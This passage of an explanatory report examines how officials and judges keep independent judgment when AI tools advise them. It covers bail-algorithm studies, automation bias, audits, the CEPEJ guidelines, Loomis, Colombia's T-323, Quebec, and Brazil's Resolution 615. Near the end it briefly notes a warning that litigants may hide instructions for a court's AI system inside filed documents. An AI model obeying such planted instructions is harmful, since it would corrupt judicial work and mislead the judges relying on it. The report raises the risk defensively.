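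*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, analysed 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in about 70 percent of cases where the judge did not see it and about 75 percent where the judge did. Seeing the recommendation explains only about 6 percentage points of the agreement, so the second figure alone would overstate how often the judge deferred to the tool. The share of people who had to post cash bail barely changed, at roughly a quarter in both groups.

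To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers looked at whether people missed court dates, committed new crimes, or committed new violent crimes. But if the judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so nobody can tell whether the judge prevented a crime or made someone pay for nothing. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

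Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose judges see the recommendation for 1,000 people and don't see it for another 1,000. Because the groups are random, about the same number of people in each would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges give that bond to 620 of these people in the first group and 600 in the second, about 20 people avoided unnecessary cash bail because of the recommendation. Researchers don't have to know who those 20 are, or how many others in both groups needlessly had to post bail.

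The tool's recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate for any of the three outcomes, and the judge's overrides were not reliably correct. But following the recommendation every time would have been worse, because the tool's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions and would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white people.

These interim results cover about 40 percent of the cases enrolled in the trial. The analysis leaves out other conditions of release, such as drug testing, and the consequences of staying in jail because you can't pay, such as losing your job.

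### Judges who override, for better or worse

A larger study from another American city is less favourable to judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

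A judge may override the algorithm because she is willing to release more people than its designers were, which is a policy difference rather than a mistake. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or faced a new arrest, and compared that number with the number among the 80 she released.

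Some of the 80 people the algorithm would release had been detained by the judge, so how they would have behaved when free is unknown. The researchers estimated this using judges who released nearly everybody below a certain score. Because the court's shift system assigned defendants to judges almost at random, those releases showed how people with such scores tended to behave when free. Without this estimate, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere between 0 and 98 percent.

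One study found that about 90 percent of the judges it examined did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent.

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, although they overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants with similar scores. The two groups were like officials C and D in the table, who had the same override rate but different skill. The better judges had similar years of experience and political affiliations to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

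The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that after they heard the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points.

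The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to use this method to pick its best judges and let only them override the algorithm. The judges also had little chance to learn from the defendant. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail. The study therefore measures how well judges override an algorithm based mostly on written reports, and judges who listened to the defendant first might do better.

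The Wisconsin tool did worse than the judge, while the algorithm in the larger study did better than most judges. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the PSA's recommendations as a whole, including the high share of people for whom it recommended cash bail. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removed differences in how many people the algorithm and the judges would release. An algorithm can rank people by risk better than a judge and still recommend bail for too many of them. Human control over the risk threshold for bail may therefore be valuable even where judges are poor at picking individual exceptions.

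### Why judges follow a recommendation

A recommendation can change a decision even if it tells the judge nothing new about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If a released person commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

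Elections also seem to affect whether judges follow algorithmic recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual practice. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made these judges follow the algorithm more without making their decisions noticeably more accurate.

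*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that AI tools have changed judges' pretrial rulings and sentences only a little, if at all. It also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to AI advice.

### When following the system works

Officials sometimes have good reason to override few of a system's recommendations. Switzerland assigns refugees to its cantons by quota, and placement officers often know little about where a given refugee would find work. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) tested software that recommends a canton for each case. Between January 2020 and June 2023, about 2,000 cases received either a recommendation designed to raise employment or a randomly drawn canton, both within the same quotas. The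 officers made the final decision without knowing which kind of recommendation they had received.

Reviewers mostly followed the software. Over the first three years, adults in the control group worked in 22.3 percent of months, and the software raised this by 2.2 percentage points. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range from almost zero to 4.3 points. By the end of the third year, at least one adult had a job in 47.7 percent of control group cases, and the share was 5.2 points higher with the software.

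The trial provides stronger evidence for the software than for the officers' review. For refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, whose first years fell largely in the pandemic, the software had no detectable effect, probably because it was trained on data from an earlier labour market. The published estimates imply that officers did not follow it any less in those years. They could hardly have noticed the problem, since they would have had to wait years to see who found work.

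Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decided which hotline reports to investigate with the help of a risk score, which a technical fault had made wrong in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could notice that a score did not fit the family because they had the caller's account and other records, whereas the Swiss officers had no comparable way to tell a good canton from a bad one.

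### From scores to language models

The systems in these field studies all give an official a score or a recommendation. A language model can also summarise a file or draft the decision, which makes some mistakes harder to spot. An official who knows a family can see that a risk score of 9 looks too high. But if a summary leaves out the payslip that proves a claimant's income, the official will notice only if she opens the original file.

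Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model, Llama 3, on the Wisconsin cases. They gave it the facts the PSA uses and had it choose between a signature bond and cash bail. It was harsher than the judge and chose unnecessary cash bail more often. But no judge saw its advice, so the test cannot show how judges would have used it. Llama 3, from 2024, is also far weaker than the models of 2026, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

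More accurate models will not necessarily make reviewers better at catching errors. If a system is wrong once in ten cases, an official regularly sees what its errors look like. If it is wrong once in a thousand, she may approve hundreds of correct draft decisions before a wrong one arrives, and by then she may have stopped checking. Claimants as a whole would still be better off with the more accurate system, but a claimant whose draft decision was wrong could not count on the official to notice.

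### Deciding before seeing the output

Having officials form their own view first can reduce automation bias. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. The 199 participants relied less on wrong suggestions than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that chooses software by staff satisfaction might reject them.

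*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models by adding a small obstacle, such as an extra button, before people can see the model's answer. Participants consulted the model less, with little effect on their accuracy. As a side effect, they also changed how often they consulted it on topics without the obstacle.

Having officials decide before they see the system's output takes nearly as long as working without the system, so few agencies could require it for every case. They could require it for a random tenth of cases and record the official's answer before and after she sees the output. If she changes 30 wrong answers to right ones and 10 right answers to wrong ones, the system is helping her. If those numbers are reversed, it is making her decisions less accurate, even though she changed her mind just as often.

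### Showing uncertainty

A system that displays its confidence could help officials decide which outputs to check more closely, provided the figure is reliable. With a reliable figure, about nine in ten of the outputs marked 90 percent confident should be correct.

Even a reliable confidence score only covers errors that the system can detect. In the housing allowance example, the May wages wrongly included back pay, but the program could not detect this because the employer had reported them and the arithmetic was right. With a confidence score, the official would have checked other files instead. It would be more useful to warn her that the May wages were more than €1,000 above those of the two previous months. The apartment price experiments suggest that showing her how the whole program works might not help her find the error.

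### Time, training and accountability

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on automated systems. *Computer Says No* (2021) similarly notes that people show less automation bias when their mental workload is lower.

An agency can give officials more time for each review without hiring more staff if it stops pretending that they review everything. If officials have ten hours to review 1,000 outputs, they can spend 36 seconds on each. If they review only 100, they can spend six minutes on each, which is enough to open the documents. The agency should say that the other 900 decisions were automated, which gives those claimants the rights that come with an automated decision. It should choose some of the 100 at random, because officials who see only the cases the software flags will never find the errors it misses.

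The evidence on training is indirect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found less automation bias in the military group. The paper attributes this to training in decision-making and in AI, but the two groups probably differ in many other ways. It also cautions that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion.

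*Computer Says No* reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information. The study of judges before elections seems to conflict with this because the judges were accountable for only one kind of mistake. Voters hear about released defendants who commit crimes, but never about detained defendants who would have stayed out of trouble. Similarly, if a caseworker's manager questions every override but no approvals, her safest choice is to agree with the computer. She would have a better reason to check its output if she had to explain how she reached every decision, whether or not she agreed with it.

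### Planting errors and auditing decisions

Airport security software measures screeners' attention directly by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, and it tells screeners whether they caught each one. A benefits agency could likewise plant wrong refusals among the files that officials review, as long as it removes them before any letters go out. This would give officials the feedback that the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment wanted, and it would keep errors from becoming so rare that nobody expects them.

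The agency must plant enough errors to estimate how often an official catches them. If she catches four out of five, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 percent to nearly 100 percent. With 40 out of 50, the range narrows to roughly 66 to 90 percent. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because an official who notices every missing signature may still overlook back pay.

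Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing officials' overrides for bias. That would catch an official who makes exceptions mainly for people like herself, but not one who approves the system's mistakes, because those cases have no override to review. An audit therefore also needs a random sample of accepted outputs. Appeals cannot replace this sample, since many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

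Benefits agencies can check for missed mistakes more easily than criminal courts can. Nobody can find out how a detained defendant would have behaved if the judge had released him, but an auditor can still establish in October whether a claimant met the income limit in May. If an auditor re-examines 200 of 10,000 refusals that reviewers accepted and finds six wrong ones, the agency can estimate that it wrongly refused about 300 people. It can then look for the cause and search the remaining files for the same mistake.

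## How do judges stay free to depart from what an AI system suggests?

Nobody can order a judge to follow an AI system's suggestion, because judges must decide independently and only a higher court may replace their decision on appeal. A benefits agency, by contrast, may tell its caseworkers to follow the software unless they find an error. Software can still influence a judge, though, especially if she reads its output before the file.

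### What courts use

The CEPEJ's *1st AIAB Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) counted 125 tools at the end of 2024, mostly in European courts, and listed 41 of them under decision support. Its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counted another 51 that contributors added to the database in 2025, 33 of them for decision support. Decision support tools made up almost two thirds of the new entries, compared with a third of the old ones. The counts are rough because many tools appear in two categories and some countries list the parts of one system separately.

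Decision support here includes programs that summarise documents, extract facts from applications, or calculate scales for sentences and compensation. The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart uses a program called OLGA to analyse and classify thousands of diesel emissions cases, in which complaints often run to more than 100 pages. A newer Bulgarian tool drafts judicial acts from case law, some of it selected by senior judges. In its first report, the CEPEJ observed that judges' systems still relied little on generative AI, which produces new text. A year later, it described a significant shift towards large language models for legal research and drafting.

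The CEPEJ knows of no court system that decides cases without any human supervision. But it relies mainly on reports from its national contacts, and supervision can range from rewriting a draft to signing it.

The CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) include an October 2025 survey of 43 member states, 33 of which replied. Of the respondents, 46 percent confirmed that their courts used generative AI. (No whole number of states out of 33 gives 46 percent, so some states may have sent more than one reply.) Of those who said yes, 74 percent named standard products such as Copilot or ChatGPT, and 52 percent named customised ones. The uses they mentioned were mostly summaries and editorial help. None mentioned estimating the outcome of a case in figures, the use that most worried the experts behind the 2018 charter.

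The shift from figures to text changes how a judge can depart from a system's output. A judge who sees a suggested award of €12,000 can choose €15,000, but a summary contains no suggested result for her to reject, and she may not notice what it leaves out.

### The CEPEJ's rules for judges

Under the guidelines the CEPEJ adopted in December 2025, an AI system's outputs never bind a judge, and nobody may make their use mandatory. Judges should keep the right to opt out of receiving suggestions, and they do not have to specifically justify departing from one. Developers should not prioritize making a system as persuasive as possible.

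The opt-out can protect a judge's independence better than the rule that outputs do not bind her. Once she has read a proposed sentence of four years, she may treat four years as her starting point even though she is free to ignore it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it would help explain why deciding first reduced over-reliance in the experiments on automation bias. But the opt-out covers only what the system shows the judge directly. If a clerk uses a language model to write the case summary, the judge still reads the facts the model selected, under the clerk's name.

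The rule on persuasion draws on a randomised trial of how persuasive language models are in conversation. Because the rule concerns design, it does little for the many courts that use standard products. For example, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Italy's judicial council is open to letting judges use Microsoft's Copilot to work on court documents that they have properly anonymised. According to the newspaper, the supplier has given assurances that data will be stored in Italy, kept separate from other customers' data and not used for training. These assurances protect confidentiality, but a judge could still receive a fluent, one-sided summary. A court could reduce that risk by having the tool set out each side's best argument, link every statement to a page in the file and leave out any proposed result.

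The CEPEJ also wants training against a "bubble effect", in which a judge impressed by the system stops consulting the original documents and case-law databases. It recommends a critical, "even dissenting" attitude to some of the system's proposals. But judges can take this advice too far. In the large American study, most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

The CEPEJ bases judges' freedom to depart from an AI system's suggestion on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and on the judge's exclusive responsibility for the decision, not on a claim that judges predict better than software. A judge who departs from a suggestion must still apply the law and give reasons, and an appeal court can correct her. This accountability is a sound reason to leave the decision with her, but courts should still find out whether judges' departures make decisions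 better or worse.

### When procedural law switches the system on

Paragraph 57 of the CEPEJ guidelines lets judges opt out of a system's suggestions, and under paragraph 58 nobody may require them to use its outputs. The opt-out is hard to reconcile with paragraph 43, under which judges should not need to do anything specific to activate a system, because procedural law should determine its use in advance. The CEPEJ's stated aim there is certainty and consistency.

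Fixed rules about when a judge uses an AI system prevent selective use and let the parties know what to expect. Without such rules, a judge might consult the system only when she expects it to agree with her, or rephrase her question until it does. Two litigants with similar cases would then get different procedures, and neither could know this in advance. The law could instead provide, for example, for a system to prepare a chronology in every case about an unpaid invoice.

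The disadvantage of letting judges opt out is that the system's output becomes the default. If a suggestion appears as soon as the judge opens the file, it may influence her before she can opt out. Workload can also make opting out unrealistic. Suppose a court schedules 12 hearings a day because the system saves half an hour of preparation for each. A judge who prepares all 12 cases without it needs six more hours, so she will use the system even if the guidelines allow her to opt out.

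Both paragraphs can be followed if procedural law controls what the system prepares and the judge controls whether and when she reads it. The system could produce an output in every case of a certain type but withhold it until the judge has noted a provisional view, and she could choose not to open it. A court that takes this opt-out seriously would also have to plan its workload so that judges have time to decide without the output. The CEPEJ does not spell out this solution, but its wording gives some support to judges' freedom where the rules conflict. Procedural laws "should" fix the use in advance, while the stronger "shall" applies to the rules that outputs "shall never be binding" and that their use shall not be mandatory.

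### Should judges explain why they disagreed?

A judge must give reasons for her decision whether or not she uses AI. Under the guidelines, she does not also have to explain why she did not accept the system's suggestion.

Requiring judges to explain only their departures from a draft would give them the same incentive to agree as caseworkers whose managers question only overrides. Suppose a judge decides 30 small claims a day and must spend five minutes writing a note each time she departs from a draft. Departing from six would add half an hour of work, while accepting all 30 would add none. The notes would also make it easy for a court president or a ministry to identify judges who often disagree.

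But recorded reasons help a court find faults in its software. If five judges reject drafts in the same month because the system applied an outdated time limit, the court needs to know before a sixth judge accepts one. A log that records only the departures would not show their common cause. Courts have little other information about how well these systems work. The CEPEJ found in 2026 that countries had no systematic way to collect data on the effects of AI applications in justice. It noted reports that AI makes legal work faster, but no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate.

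A court can keep reports of software errors separate from disagreements. A judge can then report that the software used an outdated time limit without having to defend her own decision. To learn about disagreements on the merits, the court could invite judges to explain their decisions in a random sample of cases, including cases where they accepted the suggestion, so that agreeing is no easier than departing. Explaining a departure would have to be voluntary, because the guidelines exclude a duty to do so.

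Who can see the records of judges' departures also matters. In one paragraph, the CEPEJ wants the judiciary to keep exclusive control of all technology and data, but in another it accepts infrastructure under the control of "governmental entities". A justice ministry that runs the courts' computers could count each judge's departures without asking the judge for a reason. Courts should therefore keep each judge's figures away from anyone who promotes or disciplines judges.

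### *State v. Loomis*: a secret score with warnings

In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court had to decide how a judge may use a risk score from COMPAS when nobody in the courtroom can fully explain the score. COMPAS is the commercial program that the CEPEJ charter's study describes.

The state charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS risk assessment put him at high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis received the maximum sentence on the two charges, according to Cane, in *State v. Loomis*.

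In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Rosenberg (2015) argued on Loomis's behalf that using the score at sentencing violated due process. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) deals with three objections: that Loomis could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret, that the score relied on data about groups although he had a right to an individual sentence, and that the program took his gender into account.

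The court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments. He could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the program, though he could not see how it weighed them. His sentence was still individual because the judge had also considered other factors. Counting gender made the prediction more accurate, and Loomis had not shown that the judge had relied on gender in sentencing him.

The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison somebody or how severe the sentence should be. It can help them decide whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it must not determine the answer. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score has to warn the judge that:

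- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores use group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study validating it for Wisconsin;
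- its developers intended it for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

*Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by the COMPAS supplier equivant, presents the ruling as permission to keep using the tool, while ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) emphasises the court's warnings. A critical note by Wisconsin's public defenders in *2015-16 Term* contrasts the unanimous ruling with the developer's statement that he did not design COMPAS for sentencing.

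There is good reason to doubt that these warnings preserve independent judgment. They are the same in every report, so a judge learns from them that scores can be wrong but gets no help in seeing whether a particular defendant's score is wrong. Like other general warnings, they may make her more willing to reject scores but no better at deciding which ones to reject.

The duty to name independent factors is also easy to satisfy. A long criminal record can raise the COMPAS score, and the judge can then cite the same record as independent support for the sentence. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but people often misjudge what influenced them, and an appeal court has no way to test such a statement.

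Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but considered the court's limited understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the program worked and received few answers. She wanted sentencing judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. Such a discussion would be more useful than a standard warning because each judge would have to apply the criticisms to the case at hand. Judges would also have to give reasons whether they followed a score or departed from it.

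### T-323: a judge who quoted ChatGPT

In August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled on a judge's use of a language model. A mother had gone to court on behalf of her autistic son, asking that his health insurer waive certain fees and pay for transport to his therapy. The judge who heard the appeal asked ChatGPT legal questions about autistic children's right to health, then included the questions and answers in his reasons.

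In the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), three judges found that an appeal judge's use of ChatGPT had not violated due process. ChatGPT had not replaced him, because he had already reached and reasoned his decision before he used it. The court said that AI may not take over a judge's reasoning, and set out principles for its use that include transparency, verification, privacy and human control. It also ordered the country's judicial council to prepare guidance and circulate the ruling to every court. In response, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) published a plain-language guide to the ruling.

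The court's test depends on the order of events, which is difficult to verify from a finished judgment because a judge who consulted ChatGPT first and wrote his reasons afterwards could produce almost the same text. An appeal court would need notes or a dated draft from before the consultation. The case also does not show how well the judge would have resisted bad advice, because ChatGPT's answers supported the decision he had already made.

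T-323 sets a broader rule than *Loomis* but gives judges fewer specific instructions. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court told judges which decisions a particular score must not determine. A similar list would be much harder to write for a language model, which can answer almost any question in a case. In T-323, the Colombian court instead asked whether the judge had done the reasoning himself.

### Quebec: keep AI away from the decision

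Quebec's courts recommend the kind of evidence that would help in a case like T-323. They issued common guidelines in September 2026, months after the newspaper La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited case law that did not exist. The citations raised the possibility that the judge had used generative AI, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

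The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* advise judges not to use generative AI to reason about the law, assess evidence or credibility, decide the outcome, or draft the analytical reasons. Judges may consider it for limited tasks, such as preparing a chronology from facts they have already identified or a strictly descriptive summary of a document, but they must check the result against the source. They can use an optional checklist to confirm that they formulated their own analysis before consulting the tool, kept a record of that work, and can set aside any suggestion without having to justify doing so.

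The CEPEJ mainly protects judges who receive suggestions, whereas the Quebec courts try to prevent the tool from making any suggestions about the decision. Quebec's cautious approach suits courts that say they have no approved generative AI tool yet, but it depends on separating description from assessment, which is difficult.

Suppose a witness testifies that the traffic light was red and, an hour later, admits that she was looking at her phone. A summary that mentions only the red light may be accurate, but it leaves out the best reason to doubt her. The Quebec courts recognise that only the judge may decide what is relevant. They therefore require judges to verify a summary fully, for example against their notes, the recording or the transcript, and concede that this may cancel out the time saved.

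### Luxembourg: protect the development of the law

The EU's Court of Justice adopted its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Charter* on 26 January 2026. The charter commits the Court to keeping judges and Advocates General, who write independent opinions on cases, "in full control" of judicial procedures. The Court will not entrust decisions to AI systems, and anyone who produces a document with AI assistance remains accountable for it.

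The court also warns that, as many small influences add up over time, over-reliance on AI may freeze the development of case law, reduce attention to other legal systems and help certain legal cultures dominate. This resembles the feedback loop that Ronsin and Lampos described for compensation awards. If a system shows every judge the most frequently cited judgments, those judgments could be cited even more often, even if each judge thinks independently. A right to depart from the system's suggestion in a single case does little to prevent this, because a judge may never learn of the arguments the system left out.

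Under the charter, users must check outputs for accuracy and completeness in each case and report errors or even doubts. These reports could reveal faults in the software without making judges justify their decisions. But the charter does not include a right to opt out of suggestions or a rule against asking judges why they departed from one, so the CEPEJ offers judges more on these points.

### Enforceable duties and stated aims

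The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), an advisory body of the Council of Europe, has drafted its Opinion No. 29 on AI in the judicial process. The CCJE (2026) planned to examine and adopt the draft on 23–25 November 2026, but no adopted text appears to be public yet. The opinion is addressed to the Committee of Ministers and would not create enforceable duties for judges.

| Text | Status | If a judge ignores it |
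|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Binding on Wisconsin's lower courts | A higher court can overturn the sentence |
| T-323 | Binding limit under the constitutional right to due process, plus principles of good practice | A court can set aside a decision in which AI replaced the judge |
| CEPEJ guidelines | Recommendations | No direct consequence |
| EU Court of Justice's charter | The court's own commitments and internal rules | The charter names no sanction |
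| Quebec guidelines | Recommendations | No direct consequence, but the judge answers for any error |
| CCJE Opinion No. 29 | Draft advice | No direct consequence |

The two rulings are enforceable, but they mainly prohibit extreme cases in which a score determines the result or a chatbot replaces the judge. They hardly affect a judge who reads an AI summary first and then writes her own reasons. The recommendations go further by addressing when judges see an output, how they check it and what pressure they face.

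In the August 2026 issue of *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, the bulletin of a Spanish judges' association (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026), Piñeiro Vilas argues that judicial independence should include "cognitive independence", a judge's effective ability to form her own view. Cognitive independence is harder for an appeal court to enforce than a ban on outside instructions, because the court sees the reasons a judge wrote but not how she arrived at them.

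From December 2027, the EU AI Act's binding rules on human oversight will cover systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The CEPEJ points out that courts will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use such a system. The Court of Justice has promised to comply with the Act early, as far as practically possible.

Spain already has a stricter rule, which its judicial council approved in an instruction on 28 January 2026. It prohibits AI systems from deciding cases, evaluating evidence or applying the law autonomously, according to APD's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*. The council opened a disciplinary case against a judge who had used ChatGPT to draft a judgment and forgotten to delete his questions from the text. The case was still undecided when APD reported it.

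Colombia's Constitutional Court examined a judge's conduct after he openly quoted the questions he had asked an AI system. Judges who see that disclosure leads to scrutiny have a reason to conceal their use of AI, and they might not be found out if they delete the evidence. Courts can make concealment harder by providing an approved tool that automatically records when a judge uses it. Judges could still use private chatbot accounts on their phones, a practice the CEPEJ calls "shadow AI", but they would have less reason to if the approved tool were good enough for their work.

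## What can a litigant demand when a court uses AI?

Even if a judge is free to ignore an AI system, the parties may never learn that she used one. A litigant who wants a say can demand to know that the court used AI, to see what it produced and respond, to have it left out, and to have a human judge decide.

European human rights law supports some of these demands more strongly than others, and mostly by analogy. *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, collects case law relevant to AI. Its fair-trial cases concern matters such as electronic filing, encrypted messages and judges who missed the hearing, and none concerns a court that used AI to reach its decision.

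### Knowing that the court used AI

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights has no rule on disclosing how a judge works. Judges do not usually tell the parties which database they searched or which clerk wrote the first draft of a judgment. The CEPEJ charter calls for clear notice of any AI processing before or during the case, but nobody can enforce the charter.

From December 2027, the EU AI Act's duty to notify people will extend to high-risk systems that help judges research or apply the law. The Act exempts many systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, so a court might conclude that it doesn't have to notify people about a program that summarises files.

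Without a notice, litigants may find out that a judge used AI only if the judge fails to remove signs of it, such as false citations or instructions to the AI. In 2023, a party to a case before a federal judge in Acre, in northern Brazil, looked up a precedent cited in the ruling and found that it did not exist. The judge had copied passages from ChatGPT. According to *Response to call for inputs for the thematic report* (Camacho, 2025), he first blamed a member of staff, then cited his workload and called it a "simple error". The authorities closed their investigation, but the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees Brazil's courts, reopened it. In September 2026, a court in Santa Catarina published an order that still contained the instructions to the AI (O Tempo, *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial*, 2026).

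### Brazil's Supreme Federal Court

Brazil's highest court has a strong reason to automate. *Courting AI* (Belli, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) reports that it issued 115,563 opinions in 2024, compared with 60 from the United States Supreme Court. Since 2018, the court has used a program called Victor to extract text from scanned documents and suggest to clerks whether an appeal raises one of the court's recurring legal questions. Once the court has answered such a question, lower courts apply the answer to every case that depends on it. At its launch, Victor covered the 27 most common questions and was reported to be 95 percent accurate and to save about 22,000 working hours every six months.

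Two later systems do more. VitorIA, announced in 2023, groups similar cases even if the court has not yet defined the question they share. MARIA, a generative system released at the end of 2024, drafts summaries of the justices' votes and of the facts in appeals, and prepares a first analysis of some complaints.

Belli and colleagues expect that clerks using these tools will mostly check whether the suggested legal question fits an appeal, instead of working out the question themselves. Suppose a pensioner appeals over the interest on a late payment, and the program matches her case to a question about how to calculate pensions. If the clerk agrees, the court will apply a ruling that does not answer her point. She can see this from the decision and object, even if she has never heard of Victor. But if her lawyer knew that a program had suggested the match, he might look for other appellants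 with the same problem.

Camacho, who works for the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, complains that the court introduced Victor without prior or transparent disclosure to the people who use its services. The court did announce the program in August 2018, and researchers have described it in several publications. The complaint is more convincing if Camacho means notice in individual cases, because an appellant can't learn from a press release that software sorted her appeal. The court has also released less information about its newer system, VitorIA, which may be because it built VitorIA itself but developed Victor with a university.

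### What Resolution 615 requires

The CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) replaced rules from 2020 that predated the spread of generative AI. Its chapter on "user control" treats internal and external users separately. Internal users are judges, court staff and others who work for the judiciary. External users include litigants, lawyers, prosecutors and experts.

| | Internal users | External users |
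|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI | List of models in the electronic case system | Plain-language notice of AI in the services they receive; mention in a judgment is up to the judge |
| Seeing how an output arose | Access to the data, premises and method | No equivalent right in their own case |
| Changing the output | Free to correct or reject it | A competent authority must make the final decision |
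| Refusing the tool | Never bound by its output | No right to opt out |

Under Article 33, courts must tell external users clearly that they use AI and that its proposals are only advisory. They can do this through notices on their systems, leaflets and guides. The same article lets the judge decide whether to mention AI in the text of a decision. If a judge uses generative AI to help write one, the court's internal system must automatically log this for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The resolution does not require the court to show the log to the parties.

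A litigant in Brazil may know that her court uses AI but not whether it helped write the judgment against her. A manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges describes how AI can assist at almost every stage of preparing a decision without express notice to the parties, according to Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*. Only 5.5 percent of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to CNJ data reported by Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. The CNJ's rule lets judges choose whether to disclose. Its *Resolução Nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) left that choice in place and amended only the article on the national AI committee.

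Article 1 of Resolution 615 suggests a reason for the reticence about disclosure: litigants should know about AI where applicable, but without harm to the efficiency or credibility of judicial decisions. A judge may reasonably worry that a losing party will attack a sound judgment merely because AI corrected its grammar. The court could avoid this by disclosing what the tool did. "AI summarised the witness statements, and the judge checked the summary against the recording" gives the losing party something specific to verify, while saying only that the court used AI mainly creates suspicion.

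Disclosure may also create a security risk. The Rio manual warns that parties may hide instructions to an AI system in the documents they file, and a party who knows which model the court uses could tailor the instructions to it. This is a reason to withhold technical details before the judgment, but hardly a reason to conceal afterwards that the judge used AI.

Resolution 615 gives institutions more power than it gives individuals. If there are signs that a system violates fundamental rights, the bar association, the public prosecution service and other authorised bodies can see its impact assessment and petition the national committee to consider an audit. The resolution lists contestability among its principles but creates no procedure for a litigant to challenge an output in her own case, so she must use an ordinary appeal. *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* (Barboza and Buss, 2026) argues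 that decisive stages of judging are still uncontrolled. The resolution's risk categories give this view some support, because they class assessing evidence as high-risk but summarising documents and finding relevant precedents as low-risk, although these tasks can also determine what a judge notices.

### Seeing the output and answering it

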